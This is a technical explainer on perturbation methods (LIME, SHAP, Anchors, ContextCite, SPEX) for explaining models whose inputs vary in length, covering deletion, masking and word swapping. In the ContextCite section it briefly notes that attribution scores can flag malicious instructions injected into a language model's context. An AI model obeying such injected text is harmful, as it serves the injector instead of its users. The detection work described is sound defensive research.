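# Explaining sequence models with perturbations when inputs vary in length: deletion, swapping and temporal predicates

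## How perturbation explanations work and why changing length breaks them

In machine learning, a perturbation explanation is a short description of how a model behaves near one input. A program builds it by altering the input many times, recording the model's output each time, and fitting a simple formula or rule to the results. The program doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it can explain a random forest, a neural network that reads heart traces, or a text classifier behind a web interface. Researchers call such methods model-agnostic and call the model being explained the target model.

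The description is local, meaning that it covers only one input and others similar to it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu for a patient. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can check a list like that, but nobody can check a complete account of a large model. Besides, a feature that decides this patient's diagnosis may hardly matter across all patients.

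Such lists have exposed faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out data. Their method, LIME, showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

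LIME and similar methods describe an input as a row with a fixed number of features. This suits a loan application, since every applicant fills in the same boxes. It causes trouble for sentences, heart traces and records of hospital visits, because they can have any length and the model's output may depend on the order of their elements.

### Three shared steps

Three popular methods of this kind are LIME, Kernel SHAP and Anchors. According to Liu and Zhang (2025), whose *ReX* framework adapts these methods to sequences, all three choose a set of yes-or-no tests on the input, sample altered inputs, and then learn an explanation from the test results and the target model's outputs.

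Take the sentence "Bob is not a bad boy", which a sentiment model labels positive. The yes-or-no tests are predicates, and in Liu and Zhang's account there is one for each place in the sequence. Write the original input as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and an altered input as $z$. The positional feature predicate for place $i$ is

$$p_i(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_i \in \mathrm{ran}(x,i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

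where $\mathrm{ran}(x,i)$ is the set of values that count as a match for $x_i$. For a word, only the word itself counts. For a measurement, the set can be a small interval from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$. The sentence about Bob yields six predicates, and $p_3$ is true of an altered sentence exactly when its third word is "not".

A perturbation model then produces the altered inputs by changing values at individual positions. Liu and Zhang took the replacement words in their text experiments from BERT, a language model that can fill a gap with words that suit the context. For heart traces, they drew each new number from a normal distribution centred on the old one. Suppose BERT replaces "bad" with "nice". The new sentence is "Bob is not a nice boy", and its six predicates are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The program feeds the sentence to the target model and records the output. After a few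 thousand rounds, it has a table with a row for each altered sentence, six columns of ones and zeros, and a column of outputs.

The remaining step is ordinary machine learning on that table. It produces a simple formula or rule, called the surrogate, and the methods differ mostly in what kind of surrogate they fit and how they fit it.

### What each method fits

LIME fits a weighted sum of the predicates,

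$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i\, p_i(z),$$

and picks the weights that make $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$ small, where $f(z)$ is the target model's output, usually the probability of one class. The factor $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between $z$ and the original grows, so a sentence with one altered word influences the fit much more than a sentence with five. This is weighted linear regression. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only $K$ nonzero weights. They select the $K$ features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then set the weights by least squares. The user sees a handful of words with a signed number beside each. With 5,000 samples and a forest of 1,000 trees, this took under three seconds on a laptop.

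Kernel SHAP also fits a weighted sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's weighting of samples is a heuristic choice, and they derive a different one from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start with every feature missing, add the features back one at a time in random order, and note how far the output moves when feature $i$ arrives. The average over all orders is its Shapley value:

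$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Lundberg and Lee prove that when an explanation is a weighted sum of on-off features, only these scores meet all three of the following conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output on the original input. A feature that is absent from the original must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score must not fall.

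The formula needs an output for every subset of features, which means 64 outputs for six words and over a billion for thirty. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut is to run a linear regression in which a sample with $k$ of $d$ features present has the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

For six words, the weight is 1/6 when one or five words remain, 1/24 when two or four remain, and 1/36 when three remain. A sentence reduced to one word therefore counts as much as a sentence missing one word, whereas LIME would give the reduced sentence almost no weight. When $k$ is 0 or $d$, the weight is infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, treats these two cases as hard constraints, requiring $\phi_0$ to equal the output with nothing present and $\phi_0$ plus all the scores to equal the output on the full input. When fitted on all subsets, the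 regression returns the Shapley values exactly. In practice, programs estimate them from a small sample of the subsets.

Most models cannot accept an input with missing values, so the "missing" values have to be replaced with others. The Kernel SHAP program in the SHAP software package takes the replacements from a background data set, which must be a matrix with a fixed number of columns. Different replacements give different scores because they change $v(S)$.

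Anchors drops the weighted sum and looks for a rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a conjunction of predicates that, when true, almost always keeps the target model's output unchanged. For "This movie is not bad" their example is the pair "not" and "bad": as long as both words stay, the other words can change and the model still predicts positive. Two quantities describe a rule $A$ under the distribution $D$ of altered inputs:

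$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr].$$

A rule's coverage is the share of all altered inputs to which it applies. Its precision is the share of those covered inputs that receive the original output. Ribeiro and colleagues want the rule with the most coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95.

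The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to every input, and tries adding each predicate in turn. Each candidate's precision is unknown, and estimating it requires calls to the target model. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly decides which uncertain option to sample next. The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps a confidence interval around each candidate's precision. It draws new samples only for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound is no more than a set tolerance (0.1 in the paper) above the leading candidate's lower bound. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues keep ten candidates at each round, because a greedy search that kept only the best one could not undo a bad choice.

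### Deleting one word

Now delete the first word of "Bob is not a bad boy". Five of the six words survive, in their original order. The positional predicates come out like this:

| Place | Original word | Word after deletion | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | is | false |
| 2 | is | not | false |
| 3 | not | a | false |
| 4 | a | bad | false |
| 5 | bad | boy | false |
| 6 | boy | (none) | false |

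Every word has moved one place to the left and the sixth place is empty, so every test for a word at its original place fails. LIME's weighted sum reduces to the constant $w_0$, which is also its prediction for a sentence that shares no word with the original. An anchor that requires "not" at place three and "bad" at place five does not apply. But "is not a bad boy" is still praise, though clumsy, and a sentiment model will probably label it positive.

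Deleting element $k$ from a sequence of $n$ different words falsifies $n - k + 1$ predicates, so deleting "Bob" falsifies six and deleting "boy" falsifies one. These counts depend on the word's position, not on how much it mattered to the model. With measurements, deletion can also leave predicates true when it should falsify them. If a heart trace is flat for a while, deleting one reading shifts the later ones, but the value at each position in the flat stretch can stay within $\epsilon$ of the old one, so the predicates remain true even though the readings have moved.

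None of this shows up when the altered inputs keep the length of the original, as they always do in Liu and Zhang's formal account. A surrogate can fit its own samples well and still be of no use for a sentence one word shorter. Liu and Zhang mention, as a partial exception, that some perturbation models for text can replace a word with an empty string, which extends the explanation to shorter inputs "to some extent".

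### Place or mere presence

The collapse happens because each test is tied to a position. A bag-of-words feature tests only whether a word occurs anywhere in the text, so deleting "Bob" changes one of the six values. Ribeiro and colleagues used bag-of-words features for text in the original LIME paper. The software is worth checking too, because many people use these methods without ever reading the definitions.

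By default, the text explainer in the LIME package uses the presence or absence of each word as a feature. It draws 5,000 samples, deleting every occurrence of the chosen words in each, and fits a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With the `bow` option switched off, each occurrence of a word becomes a separate feature, and the program replaces removed occurrences with the dummy string UNKWORDZ instead of deleting them. The documentation recommends switching the option off only for classifiers that use word order in some way (or when the features are single characters). This was a special case for classifiers that count words, but it is the normal case for recurrent networks and transformers, which read words in order. Under the default setting, explanations of these models cannot show the effects of word order.

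ELI5, another package that implements LIME, has a position-dependent mode for classifiers that react to a word at the beginning of a document but not at the end. According to its documentation, this mode can be noisier and may need more samples. ELI5 also deletes tokens by default, and keeps their number constant only if the user supplies a replacement string.

LIME has a separate explainer for numerical sequences, meant for recurrent networks. It flattens the series into a row with one column for each variable at each time step. This row again has a fixed length, so a series with one more time step would need columns that the explainer does not have.

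SHAP's text tool treats each token position as a feature and hides tokens by masking them. It replaces each hidden token with the tokenizer's own mask token, or with "…" if the tokenizer has none. It can merge a run of hidden tokens into a single mask, so the text may get somewhat shorter, but a mask always marks the gap. In an example from SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, one sentence contains "so" twice, and each occurrence gets its own score for the emotion "sadness", −0.326 for the earlier and −0.081 for the later. The example uses the Partition explainer rather than Kernel SHAP. This explainer arranges the tokens in a hierarchy of groups and computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who come in groups. According to SHAP's documentation, the reason for using a hierarchy is that the exact calculation then grows with the square of the number of features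 if the hierarchy is balanced, while Kernel SHAP's grows exponentially.

Neither tool has the first-word collapse on its own samples, even when it treats words by place. The program hides the words itself, so it can record "word one off, words two to six on" without inspecting the resulting text. The problem returns when someone applies the explanation to a sentence the program did not make. If a user types "is not a bad boy", there is no record of which words were switched off, and someone has to decide whether its second word is the original's third. The two count as different words under a positional predicate but as the same word under a presence feature. Masking also raises a separate concern, because a sentence full of UNKWORDZ is unlike anything in the target model's training data.

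In the ReX experiments, Liu and Zhang compare against a plain LIME that tests whether the $i$-th word matches the original $i$-th word and lets BERT replace words. This is a fair implementation of their formal definition, but the LIME package works differently by default, which affects how to read the results.

### Blindness to order

Presence features remain usable after a deletion, but explanations built on them can still mislead. Liu and Zhang report that when LIME explains a BERT-based sentiment model's output for "Bob is not a bad boy", it gives "not" a weight of 0.49 towards positive and "bad" a weight of 0.23. A user who reads those numbers in the natural way would conclude that "bad" makes a sentence more positive and expect the model to label "Bob is a bad boy" positive, but the model labels it negative.

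Both weights can be positive even when each word alone lowers the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's output is 0.5 when neither word is present, 0.3 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.9 with both. Adding "not" lowers the output by 0.2 if "bad" is absent and raises it by 0.8 if "bad" is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. For "bad" the two changes are −0.4 and +0.6, which average to 0.1. An unweighted linear regression on the four cases gives the same two values. A sum of single-word weights has no term for the words' joint effect, so that effect is split between them.

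People do get misled by this. In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues show LIME giving "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", and warn that a reader might apply that weight to a sentence containing "not good". They also asked 26 students to predict how a model would answer questions about an image. On one image, 61.5% of the students' predictions were right without an explanation and 57.5% were right after a LIME explanation, even though the share of questions they made predictions on rose from 39.8% to 71.5%. After an anchor explanation, 93.0% of their predictions were right, but they answered fewer questions. On a second image, LIME raised accuracy from 68.4% to 76.3%. The study is small, but an explanation should not make people more willing to predict and slightly less accurate, as LIME did on the first image.

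The example of Bob combines two faults, only one of which concerns order. Adding a single feature, true when "not" and "bad" both occur, would correct the sum without specifying which word comes first. Order alone distinguishes "The film was good, not bad" from "The film was bad, not good". Both sentences contain the same six words, so every presence feature has the same value for both, and any surrogate built only from such features must give them the same prediction. Anchors built from presence features cannot distinguish them either.

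Positional predicates do only a little better here. With the first film sentence as the original, the predicates at places four and six turn false for both the second sentence and "The film was long, not dull". The surrogate can detect that two places changed, but not whether a word moved or vanished.

The older way to capture order was to extract a finite automaton from the network, a diagram of states with an arrow for each possible next element, meant to imitate the model on every input. For practical tasks, these automata become too large for a person to read and take a long time to generate, so the technique has often been limited to toy networks, such as those that learn regular expressions, as Liu and Zhang (2022) point out in *REX*, the preprint of the same work. Liu and Zhang use local explanations instead. They keep the fitting procedures of LIME, Kernel SHAP and Anchors, add temporal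 predicates, which test position and order, and change the sampling so that it can delete or swap elements of the input.

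## Sampling by deleting elements

Deleting some elements of a sequence and keeping the rest in order produces a subsequence. "Bob not bad" is a subsequence of "Bob is not a bad boy", but "bad Bob" isn't, because it changes the order. Each element can be kept or deleted, so a sequence of $n$ elements allows $2^n$ choices, including keeping everything and keeping nothing. The six words in the example allow 64 choices, of which 1 keeps all six words, 6 keep five, 15 keep four, 20 keep three, 15 keep two, 6 keep one and 1 keeps none.

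In ReX, Liu and Zhang first use the existing perturbation model to replace values, then delete elements by taking a subsequence of the result, and finally swap two of the remaining elements. For example, BERT might turn the sentence into "Bob is not a nice boy", and deletion might shorten that to "Bob not nice boy". The formal definition specifies which samples are possible but not how likely each one is, and the explanation depends heavily on these probabilities.

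### How many elements to delete

The simplest rule keeps or deletes each element by a fair coin toss, which makes every subset equally likely. The number of elements kept then has a mean of $n/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. Another rule first picks a length from 0 to $n$, all equally likely, and then a random subset of that length. The mean is still $n/2$, but the standard deviation rises to $\sqrt{n(n+2)/12}$. A third rule generalizes the coin toss by deleting each element with a fixed probability $q$, which leaves $(1-q)n$ elements on average. Leave-one-out deletes exactly one element each time.

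| Rule | Mean words left of 6 | Chance that 5 or more are left | Mean sentences left of 100 | Chance that 90 or more are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every subset equally likely | 3 | 11% | 50 | practically 0 |
| Every length equally likely | 3 | 29% | 50 | 11% |
| Delete each with probability 0.1 | 5.4 | 89% | 90 | 58% |
| Delete exactly one | 5 | 100% | 99 | 100% |

Deleting each sentence of a 100-sentence document with probability 0.5 hardly gives a local explanation, because nearly every sample keeps between 40 and 60 sentences and none is close to the original. LIME's distance weighting can't fix this, since the samples are all about equally far from the original and so get about the same weight. A lower deletion rate keeps samples closer to the original but wastes model calls on short inputs. At a rate of 0.1, 53% of the samples of a six-word sentence are identical to the original.

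The rule can even change the sign of a word's weight. Take again the invented model in which adding "not" raises the output by 0.8 when "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.2 when "bad" is absent. Delete each word with probability $q$ and fit an unweighted linear regression to many samples. The weight of "not" is then

$$0.8\,(1-q) - 0.2\,q = 0.8 - q,$$

and the same calculation for "bad" gives $0.6 - q$. At a deletion rate of 0.1 the weights are 0.7 and 0.5. At 0.5 they are 0.3 and 0.1, the Shapley values from before. At 0.7 they are 0.1 and −0.1, and "bad" now counts against a positive label. The model is the same in all three cases.

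Sampling only close to the original can miss duplicated information. Suppose two sentences of a document both state the answer to a question, and the model answers correctly if it sees either. Deleting one alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. With a deletion rate of $q$, the regression gives each a weight of $q$, because each sentence matters only when the other is deleted. Coin-toss sampling therefore gives duplicates some weight, although it is a poor guide to the effects of small edits.

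### Three effects of one deletion

Deleting an element removes its information, moves every later element one place forward, and makes its neighbours adjacent. For example, deleting "not" from "Bob is not a bad boy" removes the negation, moves "a", "bad" and "boy" forward, and puts "is" directly before "a". In this case the lost negation surely accounts for most of the change in the output.

Scoring elements by deletion can misidentify what a model's prediction depends on. Liu and Zhang explain the predictions of an LSTM (a kind of recurrent network) that classifies sentiment. The model labels "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" negative and "He never fails in any exam" positive. Deleting the five words "attends any lecture, so he" from the first sentence produces the second, so a deletion-based method would count those words as strong evidence for a negative label. But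 according to Liu and Zhang's explanations, the model's prediction depends on whether "never" comes directly before "fails". The five words separate the two, and any other five might have done the same.

Measurements have the same problem. A heart trace recorded at a steady rate usually has no time stamps, so a model infers the time between two beats from the number of readings between them. Deleting ten readings from a flat stretch removes almost no information about the shape of the beats but makes the heart seem to beat faster.

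Masking leaves a marker where the element was. In "Bob is ___ a bad boy", every remaining word keeps its position, so "is" and "a" don't become adjacent. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses masking with a model that reads images and text. It replaces the image or the words with the padding token, a filler that normally occupies empty positions, to measure how much an answer depends on each.

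Running both versions allows a rough separation of the effects. Write $x_{-i}$ for the sequence with element $i$ deleted and $x_{i \to m}$ for the sequence with element $i$ masked. Then

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i}) = \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{i \to m})\bigr] + \bigl[f(x_{i \to m}) - f(x_{-i})\bigr].$$

The left side is the element's importance measured by deletion. The first bracket is the effect of losing its content, and the second is the effect of closing the gap. Suppose the output is 0.9 for the original, 0.7 with the mask and 0.3 after deletion. The element's importance is then 0.6, of which 0.2 comes from losing its content and 0.4 from closing the gap. The split is approximate because a model can react to the mask itself, which is why Hase and colleagues compared several replacement functions. Computing it takes one extra model call per element, and it shows when a score mostly reflects position.

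### What deletion can't produce

If two elements at positions $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$, both remain after deletion, their new distance is one more than the number of remaining elements between them, so it lies between 1 and $j - i$. At a deletion rate of $q$, the average distance is $1 + (1-q)(j-i-1)$. Deletion can therefore reduce distances but not increase them. It also never moves an element later in the sequence, changes the order of the remaining elements, or produces a sample longer than the original.

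This limits what a surrogate can learn. In "He never fails in any exam", the words "never" and "fails" are already neighbours, so every sample that contains both has "never" directly before "fails". No fitting procedure can determine from these samples whether the model's output depends on the two words being adjacent or only on both being present. Deleting words from the longer sentence about lectures produces some samples where the two words are adjacent and others where they are apart.

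In the sentence about Bob, "not" and "bad" are two places apart. Deletion can bring them together, but it can't move them farther apart, as in "not such a terribly bad boy", or put "bad" before "not". A program has to swap elements to reverse their order and insert elements to increase the distance between them, for example by having a language model fill in extra words.

### Repeated elements

When an input repeats an element, different deletions can also produce the same text. There are eight ways to keep or drop the three words of "very very good", but they yield only six different texts. For example, dropping either "very" leaves "very good". A program that tosses a fair coin for each word therefore produces "very good" twice as often as "very very good", while one that draws from a list of distinct subsequences, which is how Liu and Zhang's definition reads, produces them equally often.

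If the program records which "very" it dropped, the surrogate has a feature for each. But deleting either one gives the target model the same text, so with enough samples the two features get the same weight, even if the model's output depends only on the first position. Masking can separate their effects because the marker stays in the masked word's position. Deletion can usually separate them too when the repeated words aren't adjacent. For example, deleting the first "he" from the sentence about lectures gives a different text from deleting the second.

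### Tokens, words, sentences or events

Sampling by deletion first requires a choice of what counts as one element. Language models read tokens, which are often pieces of words. If a tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", deleting the first token leaves an ordinary word with the opposite meaning. Deleting whole words avoids this but usually breaks the grammar. Deleting whole sentences keeps the text grammatical, but a "she" may now refer to someone else if the sentence that named her is gone. In a patient's record, the element could be a single diagnosis code or a whole hospital visit. Deleting one code from a visit keeps every visit in its place in the sequence, while deleting the visit moves each later one a position earlier.

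Using larger units leaves fewer elements to delete, since a document of two thousand words may contain only a hundred sentences. However, the explanation then cannot distinguish between the effects of words within the same unit. If "not" and "bad" are in the same sentence, they always disappear together, so a sentence-level explanation cannot show that they depend on each other.

### Deletion on large language models

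Most recent work that deletes parts of a language model's input concerns context attribution, the task of finding which parts of the supplied text led the model to a given answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *ContextCite*. They split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and delete each one independently with probability 1/2. They then compute the probability $p$ that the model would produce its original answer from the remaining text. This takes a single pass for each set of deletions, since the model doesn't have to write a new answer. Because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1, they convert $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no such limits. Finally, they use Lasso to fit this value as a weighted sum over the sources that were kept, and each source's weight is its score.

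One example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues has 98 sentences and uses only 32 samples. An ordinary regression with 98 unknown weights and 32 data points has infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly. Lasso can still pick a good one if most of the true weights are close to zero, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues find that usually only a few sources matter to a statement. In this example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences had most of the effect on the model's answer. The effect of deleting both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a weighted sum described the model well.

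Sampling by coin toss may be a problem here because, with 98 sentences, the average sample keeps 49, and the full document lies almost ten standard deviations away from that. The surrogate is fitted to the model's behavior on documents with about half their sentences missing, but its scores are then applied to a full one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues in effect tested this by deleting only the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences from the full context and measuring how far the probability of the original statement fell. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, with the open models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, 32 samples were enough to match or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. The scores can also be used to find malicious instructions hidden in the context. The injected text received the highest score of all the sources in more than 95% of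 cases.

The assumption that few sentences matter holds less well in long conversations with AI agents. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 samples. Lasso gave only a few sentences nonzero weights. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model, ContextCite found 41.6% of the sources it should have found, and tracing the attributions back recursively raised this to 85.7%. So a sentence with zero weight in one fit isn't necessarily irrelevant. Each surrogate also describes only a single example, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out, so a new question requires a new round of samples.

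### Adding interactions

To capture the joint effects that a weighted sum misses, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the output as a sum over sets of units. If $S$ is the set of units that remain, the surrogate is

$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{T \in \mathcal{K}} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T),$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is a short list of sets and $F(T)$ is the coefficient of set $T$. Each term flips its sign whenever one of its units disappears or returns. For the invented model of "not" and "bad", the coefficients are 0.45 for the empty set, −0.15 for "not", −0.05 for "bad" and 0.25 for the pair. Apart from the constant, the pair has the largest coefficient. Multiplying the single-word coefficients by −2 gives back the weights 0.3 and 0.1.

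The sets that belong on the list are hard to find because a hundred units have 4,950 pairs and over 160,000 triples. Earlier methods that tried every combination could handle about 20 units. Kang and colleagues borrow from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. They choose the patterns of hidden words so that each large coefficient leaves a recognisable signature in the outputs, which they then decode. This works for inputs of about 1,000 units if few interactions matter. On long inputs, the resulting explanations predicted the model's outputs up to 20% better than weighted sums did.

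In one of their cases, GPT-4o mini answered an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got the question wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences had a joint effect with "pulling" and "lever", which fits the suspicion that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

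*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 units. To reduce this number, Butler and colleagues use the fact that large interactions tend to contain smaller ones. If a set of three words matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. In their tests, removing one unit from a leading interaction left another leading interaction more than 80% of the time. Gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees, learn this kind of pattern well, so the method hides random subsets, trains the trees on the model's outputs and computes the coefficients from the trees. It matches the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls and predicts the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a Lasso fit.

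Even with a tenth of the samples, Butler and colleagues use far more than ContextCite's 32. Their experiments use between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ samples, or about 1,300 to 5,200 for 98 sentences. The explanation is also much longer. About 200 coefficients are enough to keep its fidelity, but that is still too many interactions for people to read, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores. The trees also do worse when a large interaction has no smaller ones inside it.

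In their text experiments, both methods replace hidden words with the tokenizer's unknown-word token instead of deleting them, so the remaining words keep their positions. The scores therefore don't include the effects of shifted positions or new neighbours. But the distances between words also never change in the samples, so although SPEX can detect a joint effect of "never" and "fails", the interaction doesn't show which word comes first or how far apart they are.

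### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out needs one call per element, so a prompt of many thousands of tokens needs many thousands of calls. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) shows that the number of calls doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt. Its algorithm needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls to estimate every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues also prove that no algorithm restricted to the same kind of queries can do better by more than a constant factor.

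Liaw and colleagues replace the choice between keeping and deleting a token with a continuous variable that runs from 0 (keep) to 1 (remove). The output becomes a smooth function of these variables, and they expand it in a Taylor series around the full prompt. One backward pass gives the first-order effect of every token. They estimate the higher-order terms by changing all the variables together in random directions. This works if the model is stable, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, and their measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with that.

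The method has two limits for explaining sequences. It needs gradients, so it can't explain a model available only through a web interface. Also, Liaw and colleagues define leave-one-out as deleting the token, but their method gradually blocks attention to it instead. The tokens after it stay in place because they can't move forward by a fraction of a position. The experiment is therefore closer to masking, and it doesn't measure the effect of later tokens moving forward to fill the gap.

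### When the model already knows

A deletion score near zero can mean that a passage is irrelevant or that it repeats something the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly states that a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this fact in training, deleting the passage changes nothing, and the passage scores about as low as an irrelevant one.

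One experiment compared each method's ranking of passages before and after fine-tuning the model. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43 for ContextCite and three other methods, where 1 means identical rankings. The scores also couldn't distinguish passages the model had trained on from those it hadn't.

Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful. That seems too harsh on ContextCite, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues say they are looking for the causes of an answer, not the evidence for it. If the model relied on its memory, a low score for the passage is correct. But the warning still matters in practice, because someone who uses deletion scores to decide which documents to discard may discard the ones that prove the answer right.

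### Training models to predict a deletion

One could also ask the model to predict the effect of a deletion instead of running it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to make such predictions. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and added a hint with a randomly chosen letter at the end, such as "Hint: A". They ran the target model with and without the hint, and its answer changed in roughly half of the cases. They then fine-tuned an explainer model to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and, if so, to which answer.

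With Qwen3-8B as the target, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B with the same training and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without training. The untrained model predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, so it rarely reported that a hint had affected it. Deleting parts of the input is evidently a more reliable way to find out which ones mattered than asking an ordinary model.

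Li and colleagues take the gap between the two trained explainers as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings, but part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can answer the question itself, and its answer helps predict what Qwen would answer without the hint.

This deletion is also easier to predict than most. The explainer is told which element will be removed, and actually removing it would take only one more call and always give the right answer. Prediction would be worthwhile for long inputs with thousands of possible deletions, if the training carried over to them. Because the hint comes at the end of the question, removing it leaves the question's other words in place. The trained models learned to predict only the effect of losing information, whereas a deletion in the middle of a text would also shift the later words and bring separated words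 together.

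## Sampling by swapping and reordering elements

Samples made only by deletion can't separate the effect of "never" coming directly before "fails" from the effect of both words being present, as the example "He never fails in any exam" showed. These two features have identical columns in the table that a program fits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model outputs 0.9 when "never" comes directly before "fails" and 0.2 otherwise. The weights of the presence and order features must then add up to 0.7, but any split fits the data. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so it gives each about 0.35. For a sentence where "fails" comes before "never", this surrogate predicts 0.55, while the model outputs 0.2. Anchors has the same problem, because both tests, used as rules, have equal precision and coverage on these samples. Telling the tests apart requires samples that contain both words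 but make the order test false, rather than more samples of the same kind.

Deletion can supply such samples if the elements start far enough apart. In one of Liu and Zhang's examples, the explanation for an alarm on a heart trace requires at least three readings between reading 413 and reading 425. The original trace has eleven readings between them, and deletion can leave any number of these, including none, so some samples break the condition. But a program has to reorder the sequence to reverse two elements or separate two neighbours.

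### Four ways to reorder

The mildest way to reorder a sentence is to swap two neighbouring words, which turns "Bob is not a bad boy" into "Bob not is a bad boy". A program can also swap any two words, shuffle words within a small window so that none moves far, or shuffle the whole sentence.

We can compare these operations by counting the pairs of words whose order changes. Six words form 15 pairs, and an adjacent swap reverses one of them. Swapping the words at places $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$, reverses $2(j-i)-1$ pairs, because each of the two words also moves past every word between them. Swapping "Bob" and "boy" therefore reverses nine pairs, more than the 7.5 that a full shuffle reverses on average. A window that lets no word move more than two places leaves only 73 of the 720 possible orders, and "Bob" comes before "boy" in all of them.

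Combining reordering with deletion gives many more possible samples. There are $\binom{6}{k}$ ways to keep $k$ of six different words. If $k$ is at least 1, the program can make one of $k-1$ adjacent swaps or leave the words alone, so each choice yields $k$ sequences. With the empty sequence, the total is

$$1+\sum_{k=1}^{6}k\binom{6}{k}=1+6\cdot 2^5=193.$$

The sum counts the ways to mark one of the six words and then keep or delete each of the other five, which is why it equals $6\cdot 2^5$. If the program may swap any pair, each choice of $k$ words yields the unswapped sequence and $\binom{k}{2}$ swapped ones:

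$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{6}{k}\left[1+\binom{k}{2}\right]=2^6+\binom{6}{2}\,2^4=304.$$

With full reordering, the $k$ words can stand in $k!$ orders:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{6}{k}\,k!=1+6+30+120+360+720+720=1{,}957.$$

The next table gives these counts for "He never fails in any exam" and the number of sequences that reverse a particular pair of words. The six words are all different, so no sequence is counted twice.

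| Reordering after deletion | Sequences from 6 words | "fails" before "never" | "exam" before "He" | Sequences from 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one adjacent swap | 193 | 16 (8%) | 1 (0.5%) | 10.5 million |
| At most one swap of any pair | 304 | 48 (16%) | 16 (5%) | 50.9 million |
| Any order | 1,957 | 685 (35%) | 685 (35%) | $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ |

With adjacent swaps, the only sequence that puts "exam" before "He" is "exam He". A thousand samples drawn uniformly from the 193 sequences would contain it about five times, which is very little evidence about the order of those two words.

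### What one swap can reach

Still, the program can reverse any two elements by deleting everything between them and then swapping the pair, which is now adjacent. To put "bad" before "not" in the sentence about Bob, it deletes "a" and swaps the two words, which gives "Bob is bad not boy". As a result, every sample with "bad" before "not" lacks "a". A weighted sum can still separate the effect of the reversal from the effect of deleting "a", since other samples lack "a" but keep the original order. It can't be used to tell whether the reversal would have had a different effect with "a" in place.

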